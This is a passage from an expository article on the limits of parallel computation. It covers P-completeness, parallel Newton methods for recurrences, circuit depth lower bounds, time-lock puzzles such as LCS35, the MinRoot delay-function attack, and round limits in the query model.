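László Csanky had already shown in the 1970s how to solve such equations without eliminating variables. The coefficients form a matrix *A* with rows (4, 1) and (2, 3), and its square has rows (18, 7) and (14, 11). The *trace* of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal, so the traces of *A* and *A*^2 are 7 and 29. These give the determinant, (7^2 − 29)/2 = 10, and then the inverse, (7*I* − *A*)/10, where *I* is the identity matrix. The inverse has rows (0.3, −0.1) and (−0.2, 0.4). Multiplying it by the right-hand sides gives *x* = 2.7 − 0.7 = 2 and *y* = −1.8 + 2.8 =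 1, as before.

For *n* unknowns, the method needs the first *n* powers of *A* and their traces. Matrix multiplication is associative, so parallel prefix produces all the powers in about log *n* rounds of multiplication, each with a depth of about log *n*. The remaining steps also fit within a depth of order (log *n*)^2. Solving linear equations is therefore in NC, although running the usual algorithm step by step is P-complete.

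Greenlaw and colleagues therefore distinguish inherently sequential *algorithms* from inherently sequential problems. They call an algorithm inherently sequential if computing its intermediate values is P-complete, whatever its final output. In one of their examples, two algorithms produce the same output by splitting a network into the largest parts that stay connected when any single node fails. The algorithm based on ordered depth-first search, which follows each path as far as it can before backing up, is inherently sequential. The other takes time proportional to log *n* with *n*^2 processors.

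Compilers that convert ordinary programs for parallel machines usually keep the sequential algorithm, because they rarely change which intermediate values a program computes. In 1995 Greenlaw and colleagues estimated that these compilers usually speed programs up by no more than 5 to 10 times, and on rare occasions by 50. People found the much faster methods by designing new algorithms for the problem instead of converting the sequential one.

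### Guessing the whole path and correcting it

Many simulations compute each state of a system from the one before. If every step is linear, so that a state *s* becomes *as* + *b* for some numbers *a* and *b*, parallel prefix applies again, because two linear steps make one linear step:

*a*₂(*a*₁*s* + *b*₁) + *b*₂ = (*a*₂*a*₁)*s* + (*a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂).

Nonlinear steps are harder to combine. If each step replaces *s* with (*s*^2 + 1)/4, the result after two steps is a polynomial of degree 4 in the starting value, and after 20 steps the degree is over a million. One level of arithmetic can at most double the degree, so an exact formula for *T* steps needs at least *T* levels. Laurent Hyafil and H. T. Kung proved limits of this kind for nonlinear recurrences in the 1970s.

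An approximation can be much faster. It starts with a guess for the entire path, which can be poor. At each guessed state, it replaces the curve (*s*^2 + 1)/4 with its tangent, the straight line that touches it there. All the steps are now linear, so parallel prefix can solve them together to give a better path, and the process repeats from that path. This is Newton's method for solving equations, applied to every step of the simulation at once. The example below uses a starting value of 1 and a guess of 0.5 everywhere.

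| Step | True value | Guess | After one correction | After two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000 | 0.5 | 0.5000 | 0.5000 |
| 2 | 0.3125 | 0.5 | 0.3125 | 0.3125 |
| 3 | 0.2744 | 0.5 | 0.2656 | 0.2744 |
| 4 | 0.2688 | 0.5 | 0.2539 | 0.2688 |
| 5 | 0.2681 | 0.5 | 0.2510 | 0.2680 |
| 6 | 0.2680 | 0.5 | 0.2502 | 0.2679 |

After two corrections, every point on the path is within 0.0001 of its true value, and after three, within three billionths. The same holds for a path of a million steps, where each correction takes about 20 levels of parallel prefix.

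The example works so well because, once the system has settled down, a small error shrinks more than sevenfold at every step. Gonzalez, Kozachkov and colleagues (2025), in *Predictability Enables Parallelization of Nonlinear State Space Models*, show that the method's speed generally depends on whether errors shrink in this way. They call a system predictable if its largest Lyapunov exponent is negative. This exponent is the average rate at which small disturbances grow, so a negative value means that they die away. For predictable systems, under some further conditions, the method takes time of order (log *T*)^2 for *T* steps, with one factor of log *T* for the number of corrections and the other for the depth of each.

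In a chaotic system the exponent is positive. If errors double at every step on average, an error of one billionth in an early state grows to the size of the whole signal in about 30 steps. The later part of the path can't be right until the earlier part is right to many digits, so the parallel method has to correct the path gradually from start to end. In experiments with recurrent neural networks, Gonzalez and colleagues found that the number of corrections rose sharply just where the exponent changed sign. On an H100, a widely used AI chip, the parallel method was about ten times faster than step-by-step computation for predictable networks and about ten times slower for chaotic ones.

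They also tried nine standard chaotic systems, with paths of 30,000 steps. For the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in the atmosphere, the method took 30,000 corrections, so it offered no speedup over computing the steps in order. They then replaced each system with an *observer*, a copy that is repeatedly adjusted towards the original's true state using partial measurements. The Lorenz observer is predictable, and the method took 3 corrections. A system needs to be predictable only on average. In another experiment, the path passed repeatedly through an unstable region between two stable ones, and the number of corrections still grew more slowly than the length of the path.

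However, a chaotic system isn't necessarily sequential. Gonzalez and colleagues analyse methods that start from a guessed path and reduce its inconsistencies, and other shortcuts may exist. A well-known chaotic rule replaces *s* with 4*s*(1 − *s*) at each step, which doubles small errors on average. If *s* starts at sin²(*θ*), its value after *t* steps is sin²(2^*t* · *θ*). With enough digits of *θ*, one can compute any step without computing the earlier ones.

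### Large speedups without a shallow method

Some problems will resist all these approaches, but extra processors may still speed them up. A parallel running time of √*n* is polynomial, yet much shorter than a sequential running time of *n*. People sometimes overlook this and conclude that extra processors are useless. In the lecture slides *The Parallel Computation Thesis*, Bruda (2023) reasons that P-complete problems probably can't be solved in polylogarithmic time, which leaves polynomial time, "no better than solving them sequentially".

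Gaussian elimination with partial pivoting is a P-complete procedure, but it still leaves room for a very large speedup. With 10,000 unknowns, it takes about 670 billion additions, subtractions and multiplications. Each of the 10,000 stages needs at most 14 levels of comparisons to find the largest coefficient and three more of arithmetic, so the depth is at most about 170,000. The work is nearly four million times the depth, so the existing algorithm can keep a few million workers busy.

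The circuit value problem itself often allows as much parallelism. A circuit of 10^12 gates with a depth of 10^6 might have a million gates at each level. One worker needs 10^12 units of time to evaluate it, while a million workers going level by level need 10^6, a speedup of a million. Jeffrey Vitter and Roger Simons found similar speedups for circuits with many more wires than gates. If each of *n* gates takes input from a large share of the earlier ones, one processor has to read on the order of *n*^2 wires. Many processors can evaluate the gates one at a time, reading all the wires into each gate in parallel. This takes roughly *n* units of time, or about the square root of the input's length.

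Anne Condon asked how far such speedups can go. She called a problem *strictly P-complete* if it has a known parallel method, and improving that method by even a small power of *n* would give every problem in P a speedup that grows as a power of that problem's running time. Her main example is evaluating a square circuit, which has as many gates on each level as it has levels, like the one with 10^12 gates. This takes about √*N* parallel time for a circuit of *N* gates, ignoring factors of log *N*.

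The argument that this is hard to beat starts from ordinary programs. Condon showed that a program of *t* steps can be converted into a square circuit with depth about *t* and about *t*^2 gates. If a method could evaluate a square circuit of *N* gates in time *N*^0.4 instead of *N*^0.5, it would run the program in (*t*^2)^0.4 = *t*^0.8. A program of a million steps would then take about 63,000, and longer programs would gain more. Nobody knows how to do this for programs in general with a realistic number of processors. According to Greenlaw and colleagues, computing the greedy independent set in a given order much faster than √*n* faces the same obstacle. Only one other strictly P-complete problem was known in 1995, so most P-complete problems lacked such evidence about how much speedup is possible.

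### Square-root time for any computation

Every computation can be sped up greatly with an unrealistic number of processors. Patrick Dymond and Martin Tompa proved that a parallel machine with shared memory can do in about √*T* time whatever a Turing machine does in *T* steps. Their proof uses the same idea as the one for carries, on a much larger scale.

Suppose the Turing machine runs for a million steps. In 1,000 steps its head can move at most 1,000 cells either way, so the outcome depends only on the machine's state and the 2,001 cells around the head. Before the run begins, the parallel machine builds a table that gives the outcome for every possible combination of state and cell contents. A separate processor computes each entry by simulating 1,000 steps. The run then takes 1,000 look-ups, each covering 1,000 steps, so the total time is roughly 2,000 units instead of a million.

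The table would be enormous, because even with just two symbols, 2,001 cells have 2^2001 possible contents, a number with over 600 digits. A billion processors would be enough for a table that covers about 14 steps, if the machine had hardly any internal states. Greenlaw and colleagues report that with a feasible number of processors the method gives only a constant-factor speedup, and that they knew of no stronger general result.

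So the theorem that every computation can be parallelised has no practical use. It does show why it matters that the definition of NC allows only a polynomial number of processors. Someone who says that a chain of steps can't be shortened usually means that shortening it would take too many resources.

### When membership in NC does not help

Even an NC algorithm can need too many processors to be practical. Greenlaw and colleagues suggest that the practical limit may be about (log *n*)^2 time with *n*^2 processors, and probably closer to *n* log *n* processors. Many NC algorithms need far more processors than that.

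Csanky's method for solving linear equations, in its simplest form, multiplies *n* matrices of *n* rows and columns, which takes about 2*n*^4 operations. For 10,000 unknowns that is 2 × 10^16, about 30,000 times the work of Gaussian elimination. It also magnifies rounding errors, which elimination programs control by pivoting. With four million processors, Csanky's method needs at least five billion units of time, by the lower bound *W*/*p*. Elimination with pivoting needs at most about 340,000, by Brent's bound. Elimination with pivoting is therefore more than ten thousand times faster on that machine, even though it is P-complete and Csanky's method is the one that puts the problem in NC.

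## Proved limits, and tasks built to be sequential

P-complete problems are inherently sequential only if NC differs from P, which is believed but unproved. Mathematicians have proved some limits on parallel computation without assuming this, but the strong ones apply only to machines that lack some ordinary ability. Cryptographers wanted tasks that take a long time no matter how many computers someone owns, so they designed some without waiting for better proofs, hoping that nobody would find a shortcut.

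### Parity with a fixed number of levels

The *parity* of *n* bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Suppose a circuit's gates can have any number of inputs, but the circuit can have only a fixed number of levels, however large *n* is. With two levels, it can have a row of "and" gates, each taking some of the bits or their opposites as inputs, and one "or" gate that combines their outputs. Every "and" gate then needs all *n* bits as inputs, because if one were left out, flipping that bit would change the parity but not the gate's output. Each "and" gate can therefore output 1 for only one combination of bits, so the circuit needs a separate gate for every combination with odd parity. For 30 bits, that is about 537 million gates.

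Adding levels reduces the number of gates needed to compute parity, but Johan Håstad proved in 1986 that for any fixed number of levels *d*, the number of gates must still grow at least exponentially in *n*^(1/(*d* − 1)). His proof sets most of the input bits at random. A wide "and" gate outputs 0 if any of its inputs is 0, so the random bits settle most of the wide gates, and what is left is simple enough to merge two levels into one. The circuit must still compute parity on the remaining bits, but with one fewer level.

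Parity is still easy for parallel machines, because combining a million bits in pairs takes only 20 levels of xor gates. Håstad's theorem shows that the depth cannot stay constant as *n* grows, which is much weaker than showing that a task needs great depth.

### Circuits without "not" gates

For monotone circuits, which have only "and" and "or" gates, theorists have proved much more. Mauricio Karchmer and Avi Wigderson found that circuit depth equals the length of a certain conversation. Alice has an input for which the circuit outputs 1, and Bob has one for which it outputs 0. They want to find a bit that is 1 in Alice's input and 0 in Bob's. Both know the circuit, so they can start at the output and work backwards. At an "or" gate, Alice names an incoming wire that is 1 for her. At an "and" gate, Bob names one that is 0 for him. Each level takes one bit of conversation, and they end at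 an input bit of the kind they want. A shallow circuit therefore gives a short conversation, and the converse also holds. Theorists can therefore prove that every monotone circuit for a task is deep by proving that every such conversation is long.

Suppose Alice's network connects two points, *s* and *t*, Bob's does not, and they need to find a link that Alice has and Bob lacks. Bob marks every point he can reach from *s*, so Alice's path from *s* to *t* starts at a marked point and ends at an unmarked one. Alice names the midpoint of her path, Bob tells her whether he has marked it, and they keep the half that still runs from a marked point to an unmarked one, repeating this until one link is left. With 1,024 points, each name takes 10 bits and each reply takes one, so the 10 halvings they need at most take about 110 bits. In *Monotone circuits for connectivity require super-logarithmic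 depth* (1988), Karchmer and Wigderson proved that no method can shorten this conversation by more than a constant factor. Monotone circuits that decide whether a network of *n* points connects *s* and *t* therefore need a depth of order (log *n*)^2.

That is still polylogarithmic. In *Separation of the monotone NC hierarchy* (1997), Ran Raz and Pierre McKenzie went further and found functions that monotone circuits of polynomial size can compute, but only with a depth of at least *n*^*ε* for some fixed *ε* above 0. So NC is smaller than P if circuits may not use "not" gates.

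This doesn't settle the question for ordinary circuits. Any circuit can be made monotone if it also receives the opposite of every input bit, but the circuits in these theorems don't receive the opposites. Without them, a monotone circuit can need far more depth. Cavalar and Oliveira (2023), in *Constant-depth circuits vs. monotone circuits*, showed that for every power *k*, there is a function that needs monotone depth of order (log *n*)^*k*, although ordinary circuits of polynomial size with wide gates compute it in a constant number of levels.

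### Machines that cannot read digits

Ketan Mulmuley restricted the machine differently. In his model, processors with a shared memory can add, subtract, multiply and compare whole numbers of any size in one unit of time, but they can't look at a number's binary digits. In *Lower bounds in a parallel model without bit operations* (1999), he proved that such a machine cannot find a minimum-cost flow through a network of *n* nodes in √*n*/*b* units of time, for some constant *b*, even with 2^(√*n*/*b*) processors. A similar bound holds for maximum flow, and both problems are P-complete.

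The model covers many of the parallel algorithms that people use. Grochow (2014), in the lecture notes *CSC 2429*, lists methods for shortest paths, linear programming and much of computational geometry, as well as Csanky's method for linear equations. Léchine (2023), in *Revisiting Mulmuley*, adds that every maximum-flow algorithm he knows of treats capacities as quantities and ignores their digits. A polylogarithmic method for network flow would therefore have to be an unfamiliar kind of algorithm, which is some evidence that no such method exists.

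But the same machine is slow to determine whether a large number is odd or even, which an ordinary computer does by reading the last digit. Each multiplication can at most double the degree of the polynomials being multiplied, so after *t* steps the machine has computed polynomials of degree at most 2^*t* in its input. It gets information about the input by comparing such polynomials, and a polynomial of degree 2^*t* changes sign at most 2^*t* times, whereas the correct answer changes at every whole number. Counting the possible outcomes of the comparisons shows that a billion processors cannot determine whether every 1,000-bit number is odd or even in 20 steps.

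Mulmuley's bounds still hold if the machine can read the last digit, but according to Grochow, a machine that could also extract the middle digits quickly would be as powerful as the ordinary machines that define NC. Léchine, who found a much simpler proof of the maximum-flow result, thinks the model's weakness reduces the hope of extending such techniques to NC and P themselves.

### What is known about ordinary circuits

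The proved lower bounds on the depth of ordinary circuits are tiny. The best one for an explicit function in P is about 3 log *n*, for circuits of two-input "and" and "or" gates that may also read negated inputs. An *explicit* function is one that somebody can actually specify, rather than one shown to exist by a counting argument. Håstad proved the bound in the 1990s by showing that a certain function needs a formula of size nearly *n*^3, where a *formula* is a circuit that uses the result of each gate only once. According to *Circuits and Proofs*, any circuit of depth *d* can be unfolded into a formula of size at most 2^*d*, so a circuit for Håstad's function needs a depth of about 3 log *n*. *Toward Better Depth Lower Bounds* (2024) reports that nobody had improved this bound, apart from its smaller terms, in more than 25 years.

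For a million input bits, log *n* is about 20, so the bound is roughly 60 levels. Any function that depends on all of its inputs already needs 20, for the same reason that adding 1,024 numbers takes 10, so decades of work have improved on the obvious bound by a factor of three. Proving that a problem lies outside NC would require showing that its depth eventually exceeds every power of log *n*, and (log *n*)^3 alone is already 8,000 here. There are so many more functions than shallow circuits that nearly all functions of a million bits need close to a million levels. But nearly all of these functions lie far outside P, and nobody knows how to prove that any particular function in P needs even 100 levels.

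The proved limits on the number of gates are also weak. *Circuit Depth Reductions* (2018) notes that nobody has proved, for any explicit function, that the number of gates has to grow faster than in proportion to *n*.

Theorists have not been able to prove in general that a two-stage task takes about as long as its two stages added together, even when the second stage needs the answers from the first. Suppose the first stage solves many copies of one problem in parallel, and the second solves another problem whose inputs are those answers. The obvious circuit does one stage after the other, so its depth, which measures parallel time, is the sum of the two depths. Karchmer, Raz and Wigderson conjectured that no circuit can do much better. *On the works of Avi Wigderson* (2023) describes the conjecture as still wide open, despite partial results. A proof would show that some problem in P lies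 outside NC1, the lowest level of NC, because stacking many small stages would give a function that needs a deep circuit.

### Time-lock puzzles

In *Time-lock puzzles and timed-release Crypto*, Rivest, Shamir and Wagner (1996) studied how to encrypt a message so that nobody can read it until a chosen time. A bidder might want to seal a bid until an auction closes, or a diarist to keep a diary secret for fifty years. Encrypting the message with a short key, throwing the key away and leaving the reader to try every possible key would give an unreliable delay. The search divides perfectly among computers, so a reader with a thousand of them would finish a thousand times sooner, and a lucky reader might find the key early.

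Their solution was repeated squaring. The sender multiplies two large secret primes, *p* and *q*, to get a modulus *n*, and publishes *n*, a starting number and a number of squarings, *t*. The reader squares the starting number, divides by *n*, keeps the remainder, squares that, and so on for *t* squarings. The reader uses the final remainder to recover the key to the message. With *p* = 11 and *q* = 23, the modulus is 253. If the starting number is 2, the first ten squarings give these remainders.

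| Squarings | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder | 4 | 16 | 3 | 9 | 81 | 236 | 36 | 31 | 202 | 71 |

Each squaring needs the remainder from the previous one, so anyone who doesn't know a shortcut has to do a million squarings one after another.

Someone who knows the factors, 11 and 23, can do it in about 30 steps. Squaring 2 a million times gives 2 raised to the power 2^1,000,000. Powers of 2 repeat modulo 253 in a cycle whose length divides (11 − 1)(23 − 1) = 220, so only the exponent's remainder on division by 220 matters. That remainder is 56, and finding it takes about 25 squarings and doublings of small numbers. Since 56 = 8 + 16 + 32, the answer is the product of 2^8, 2^16 and 2^32 modulo 253. The table gives these as 3, 9 and 81 in its third, fourth and fifth entries. Their product is 2,187, which leaves a remainder of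 163 on division by 253.

(The example is too small to be secure. The 21st squaring gives 4 again, so the remainders repeat from there on, and anyone can factor 253. Real puzzles use a modulus with hundreds of digits.)

The sender needs this shortcut as much as the reader must lack it. Without it, making a ten-year puzzle would take ten years.

Rivest and colleagues claimed only that repeated squaring *seems* to be intrinsically sequential. They knew of no obvious way to parallelize it much, apart from a little parallel work inside each squaring. They did not appeal to P-completeness, which would not have been enough. A puzzle has to be slow for the particular numbers the sender chooses, and a problem can be P-complete because of just a few very hard cases.

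### The LCS35 puzzle

In April 1999, MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science celebrated its 35th anniversary with a time capsule. The laboratory planned to open it after another 35 years or when somebody solved LCS35, a time-lock puzzle supplied by Ronald Rivest. Solving the puzzle required about 80 trillion squarings, according to MIT CSAIL's *Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle, and Time Capsule of Innovations* (2019).

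Bernard Fabrot, a self-taught programmer from Belgium, solved the LCS35 puzzle on 15 April 2019, some 15 years early. He used an ordinary Intel i7 processor. Hackaday's *MIT Cryptographers Are No Match For A Determined Belgian* (2019) stresses that it was not a supercomputer, and *A Programmer Solved a 20-Year-Old, Forgotten Crypto Puzzle* adds that he dedicated a single core to the task. Rivest (2019), in *LCS35 Time-Lock Crypto Puzzle*, gives the running time as three years and three months. A second group, Cryptophage, finished on 10 May after only two months, using an FPGA, a chip whose circuits can be configured for a particular job.

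| | Running time | Squarings per second (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Planned in 1999 | 35 years | 72,000 |
| Fabrot, one processor core | 3 years 3 months | 780,000 |
| Cryptophage, FPGA | 2 months | 15 million |

The rates in the last column are 80 trillion squarings divided by the running times. Rivest's forecast was too long by a factor of about 11 for Fabrot and about 200 for Cryptophage, but his assumption about parallelism held. Both solvers did each squaring faster rather than dividing the chain of squarings among many computers. Part of the FPGA's advantage probably came from multiplying many pairs of digits in parallel within each squaring.

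The date Fabrot finished also depended on when he started. A time-lock puzzle gets closer to being solved only while someone is computing, as Rivest and colleagues pointed out in 1996, and a solver who starts late on a faster machine can overtake one whose machine has been running for years. Rivest has since issued a new puzzle, which he expects to last at least another 15 years.

### Verifiable delay functions and MinRoot

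A *verifiable delay function* is a task that takes a prescribed time even on a parallel machine, and its answer comes with a proof that anyone can check quickly. One use is to protect random draws from manipulation. Ethereum, a blockchain network, randomly chooses the participants who will add its next blocks, using values that 32 earlier participants contribute in turn. The last of them can try several values and submit the one that gives the most favourable result. A delay function would prevent this by making the result take longer to compute than the time available for choosing.

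Researchers at the Ethereum Foundation designed MinRoot for this purpose. The function repeatedly takes fifth roots modulo a prime of about 256 bits, typically about a trillion times. The standard way to take one root is a chain of about 254 squarings, which a specially built chip does in 230 billionths of a second. Checking a root is much quicker, since raising a number to the fifth power takes only three multiplications. The designers claimed that nobody could compute MinRoot more than twice as fast as the standard method, even with 2^128 processors.

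In April 2023, the foundation invited a group of cryptographers to test the claim, and they refuted it within three days (Leurent, Mennink and colleagues, 2023, *Analysis of MinRoot*). Their method uses the fact that the root of a product is the product of the roots. It computes the roots of many small primes in advance, then looks for a way to write each new number as a product of those primes.

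Cube roots modulo 101 give a small example. Suppose we have stored the cube roots of 2, 3 and 5, which are 26, 53 and 54 because their cubes leave remainders of 2, 3 and 5 when divided by 101. We need the cube root of 79, which is prime, so the stored roots don't help directly. But adding 101 doesn't change a number's remainder, and 79 + 101 = 180 = 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 5. The root is therefore the remainder of 26 × 26 × 53 × 53 × 54, which is 92, and 92^3 does leave 79. These five factors can be multiplied in three rounds, with the multiplications in each round done in parallel. For large numbers, one has to try a great many multiples of the modulus before finding a sum that factors into primes with stored roots, but separate processors can try them all at once.

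*Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions* (Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues, 2024) gives several versions of the attack. One uses about 537 million processors and a table of about a trillion entries to take a root in 13 units of time instead of 256, which is about 20 times as fast. Another uses 34 million processors and is 3.7 times as fast as the standard method.

These figures ignore the time processors take to communicate, which could cancel the gain. Light travels only about 70 metres in the time the standard chip takes for one root. A machine twice as fast must therefore fit into a sphere about 35 metres across, together with its power supply and cooling. Biryukov and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could build a machine that benefits from the attack. They also found no way to skip rounds, so the trillion roots still have to be computed one after another, although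 each takes fewer steps than the designers had assumed.

The attack nevertheless shows how an assumption of this kind can fail. Two older functions, Sloth++ and VeeDo, relied on the same assumption about roots. Leonard Adleman and Kireeti Kompella had published the basic idea of the attack in 1988. Herold, Kadianakis and colleagues suggest in *Statement regarding the public report on the analysis of MinRoot* that it had gone unnoticed because using millions of processors to speed up a basic operation slightly is so wasteful that few people had studied it. A task may have no known parallel method because nobody has had much reason to look for one. The foundation's cryptographers put their plans on hold and advised against using verifiable delay functions in Ethereum for the time being.

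### How much the factors are worth

The attack on MinRoot needs half a billion processors for a speedup of 20. Someone who knows the two prime factors of a time-lock puzzle's modulus can get a far larger speedup on a single processor. For a puzzle with a 2,048-bit modulus and 80 trillion squarings, they need only about 2,100 squarings, roughly 46 to reduce the exponent and 2,047 to raise the starting number to the reduced power. That shortens the chain by a factor of about 38 billion. The depth of the puzzle therefore depends on what the solver knows.

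Extra processors may help to factor the modulus. Fourteen processors can factor 253 in one step if each tests one divisor from 2 to 15. The same method would need about 2^1024 processors for a 2,048-bit modulus. Better factoring methods need far fewer, but Rivest and colleagues judged that, with large enough primes, factoring would still take much longer than doing the squarings. Factoring may be the only way to avoid the squarings. Biryukov and colleagues cite a proof that, for methods restricted to basic arithmetic on the remainders, speeding up repeated squaring is equivalent to factoring the modulus.

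The Ethereum Foundation had originally planned to use repeated squaring, which has had much more scrutiny than MinRoot. A public lottery based on repeated squaring is fair only if nobody knows the modulus's factors, including whoever makes the modulus. The foundation therefore wanted many parties to generate it jointly, so that none of them would learn the primes. During an audit, the security firm ZenGo found an attack on that procedure, and the foundation switched to MinRoot.

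## Experiments as rounds of questions

Someone who receives a time-lock puzzle has all the information needed to solve it and lacks only time, whereas an experimenter usually lacks information. Calculation alone won't show for certain which of a thousand compounds kills a new bacterium, so somebody has to test them. A large enough laboratory can test all thousand on the same day. But if the results determine which compounds to try next, the second round of tests can't start until the first is finished.

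Theorists study this situation with the *query model*, which suits research that has to get information from the world. The answer to a task lies in a source called an *oracle*, and the only way to learn about it is to ask questions of a fixed kind. A *round* is a batch of questions asked together, before any of them has been answered, and theorists measure a task by the number of rounds it takes. *Complexity of Highly Parallel Non-Smooth Convex Optimization* (Bubeck, Jiang and colleagues, 2019) uses the familiar terms *depth* for the number of rounds and *work* for the total number of questions.

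### A million possibilities, 1,000 questions at a time

With a million possibilities, asking 1,000 questions per round instead of one can give a speedup of 1,000, of 10 or of almost nothing.

Suppose one of a million boxes contains a prize and each question opens one box. The search takes up to a million rounds with one question per round, but only up to 1,000 rounds with 1,000 questions per round, a 1,000-fold speedup. Finding a box empty doesn't help us choose the next one, so we lose nothing by opening another 999 before seeing what was in it.

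Now suppose the possibilities are a million doses of a drug, from weakest to strongest, and we want the weakest one that works. If a dose works, so does every stronger one, and we know that the strongest works. If we can run only one test at a time, we can try the middle dose, discard half the range and repeat, which takes 20 rounds because 2^20 is just over a million. With 1,000 tests per round, we can divide the range into 1,001 parts of at most 1,000 doses each. The first round finds the part that contains the answer, and the second tests the doses in that part. This takes two rounds instead of 20, so it is 10 times faster. A larger laboratory would still need two rounds unless it could run 999,999 tests at once, one for every dose except the strongest.

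Snir (1985) shows in *On Parallel Searching* that searching *n* ordered entries with *p* questions per round takes log(*n* + 1)/log(*p* + 1) rounds, and that no method does better in the worst case. The speedup over asking one question at a time is about log₂(*p* + 1), so doubling the number of questions per round adds only about one to the speedup.

*Pointer chasing* gains even less. Suppose a table has a million entries, each containing the number of another entry. We read entry 1, then the entry it points to, and so on until we have followed 20 pointers. With one question per round, this takes 20 rounds. With 1,000 questions per round, we know which entry to read with one of them and have to guess with the other 999. If the pointers are random, a guess helps only when the chain later reaches an entry we have already read. After ten rounds we have read 1% of the table, so there is a 1%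 chance that we have already read the next entry. Over the whole chain, the guesses save about a fifth of a round on average.

Making enough guesses amounts to reading the whole table. For a table of *N* entries and a chain of *k* pointers, with *p* entries read per round, *Quantum advantage and lower bounds in parallel query complexity* (2024) proves that any method without randomness needs on the order of *k* or *N*/*p* rounds in the worst case, whichever is smaller. With a million entries, *N*/*p* falls below 20 only when *p* exceeds 50,000.

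| Questions per round | Rounds for the boxes | Rounds for the doses | Rounds for the chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 20 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 20 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These are worst cases. The last row is the same for every task because there is no need to choose questions when you can ask one for every possibility. The interesting limits are therefore for tasks with far too many possibilities to ask about each one. A task with *n* unknown yes/no features has 2^*n* possibilities, and theorists typically allow only a number of questions per round that is polynomial in *n*.

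### Why these limits need no assumption about NC

We can prove the limit for the chain by supposing that an opponent fills in the table while we read it. Whenever we read the entry at the end of the chain so far, the opponent writes the number of an entry that we haven't read and aren't reading in this round. The opponent writes a 1 in every other entry we read. As long as unread entries remain, each round extends the known part of the chain by exactly one pointer. The replies all fit a table that could have existed from the start, and our method would need just as many rounds on that table.

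We can finish in 20 rounds with 20 questions, but by the same argument, we have to read all million entries to be certain of finishing in 19. *An Exact Rounds-versus-Queries Trade-off for Pointer Chasing, Machine-Checked in Lean 4* (2025) proves how many questions each number of rounds requires, and a computer has checked the proof.

This argument holds however cleverly or quickly we think between rounds. The missing pointer is not in the answers we have, so no calculation can extract it. A circuit has all its input bits from the beginning, so a proof that it must be deep has to rule out every calculation on them. This is why the proved lower bounds on circuit depth are so small, while the query model has proofs that certain tasks need *n*^(1/3) rounds. Those proofs would hold even if NC equaled P. Snir's limit for ordered search likewise holds even if each processor can do any amount of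 computing in a single step.

### Questions about sets

*The complexity of parallel search* (Karp, Upfal and Wigderson, 1988) studies a task in which each question can be about many elements at once. There are *n* elements, and a hidden rule determines which sets of them are *independent*. We can ask whether any given set is independent, and we want to find an independent set that would stop being independent if we added any other element. For example, the elements might be links in a communication network, where a set of links is independent if it contains no loop.

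Under that rule, if one independent set is smaller than another, we can always add some element of the larger set to the smaller one and keep it independent. A rule is a *matroid* if it has this property and every subset of an independent set is also independent. A *basis* is an independent set that we can't enlarge without losing independence. We can find one by going through the elements in order, asking whether adding each one would leave the set independent, and keeping it if so. With one question per round, this takes a million rounds for a million elements.

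Karp and colleagues found a much faster method. We split the million elements into 1,000 groups of 1,000. In a single round, we ask about the first element of each group, the first two, the first three and so on, which takes a million questions. If some whole group is independent, we put all 1,000 of its elements into the basis. Otherwise, every group has a first element that makes its set dependent. That element adds nothing to those before it, so we can discard it from each group. Either way, the round settles 1,000 elements. The groups shrink as fewer elements remain, so the method needs about 2,000 rounds in all, a speedup of about 500.

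They also proved that some matroids need about *n*^(1/3) rounds, even when each round can contain polynomially many questions. For a million elements that is 100 rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. They concluded that even randomized algorithms cannot make effective use of extremely many processors. Nobody narrowed the gap between *n*^(1/2) and *n*^(1/3) for nearly forty years, until Khanna, Putterman and Song reduced the upper exponent from 1/2 to 7/15, or 0.467, and later to 3/7, or 0.429, in *An Õ(n^(3/7)) Round Parallel Algorithm for Matroid Bases*. Their method sometimes spends several rounds learning about the structure of the matroid before it adds or discards anything.

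Finding a basis takes far fewer rounds for networks, where Khanna and colleagues showed that about log *n* are enough. *Random Deletion for Circuits in Regular Matroids* (Chandrasekaran, Chekuri and Zhu, 2026) extended this result to regular matroids, a broader family that includes networks. Like the planar monotone circuits, networks and regular matroids are special cases with enough structure to allow a shortcut.

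The difficulty disappears for every matroid if we can ask for the *rank* of a set, meaning the size of its largest independent subset. With five elements, we ask in a single round for the rank of the first one, the first two, and so on up to all five. If the answers are 1, 2, 2, 3 and 3, the rank rises at the first, second and fourth elements, and those three form a basis. *Efficient Matroid Intersection via a Batch-Update Auction Algorithm* (2024) describes this one-round method, which needs only *n* questions for *n* elements.

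Rank questions lose this power if the set must be independent in two matroids at once. Chakrabarty, Chen and Khanna proved in *A Polynomial Lower Bound on the Number of Rounds* (2021) that finding the largest such set takes about *n*^(1/3) rounds even with rank questions.

### Hidden directions in convex optimization

Convex optimization is the task of finding the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of *n* variables. Each question is a point, and the answer is the function's height and slope there. The simplest method, gradient descent, repeatedly takes a step downhill. If the function is *nonsmooth*, meaning that the bowl can have sharp creases, asking about a million points at once and moving towards the best may help very little.

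Arkadi Nemirovski proved a limit of this kind in 1994, in *On Parallel Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization*. To come within *ε* of the minimum over a cube, a method that asks one question at a time needs about *n* log(1/*ε*) rounds. With *K* questions per round, it still needs at least a constant times

(*n*/ln(2*Kn*))^(1/3) · ln(1/*ε*).

For a million variables, raising *K* from a thousand to a million lowers this bound by only 9%. The formula allows a very large speedup over asking one question at a time, but doesn't show whether any method achieves it. It does show that the number of rounds can't fall to a handful unless *K* is astronomically large.

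The proof uses a function that works much like a chain of pointers. Bubeck and colleagues' version starts from *N* hidden directions, chosen at random and at right angles to one another. Each direction contributes a term equal to how far a point lies along it, minus a small offset of one unit for the first direction, two for the second, and so on. The function's value is the largest of these terms, so minimizing it requires moving away from every hidden direction at once.

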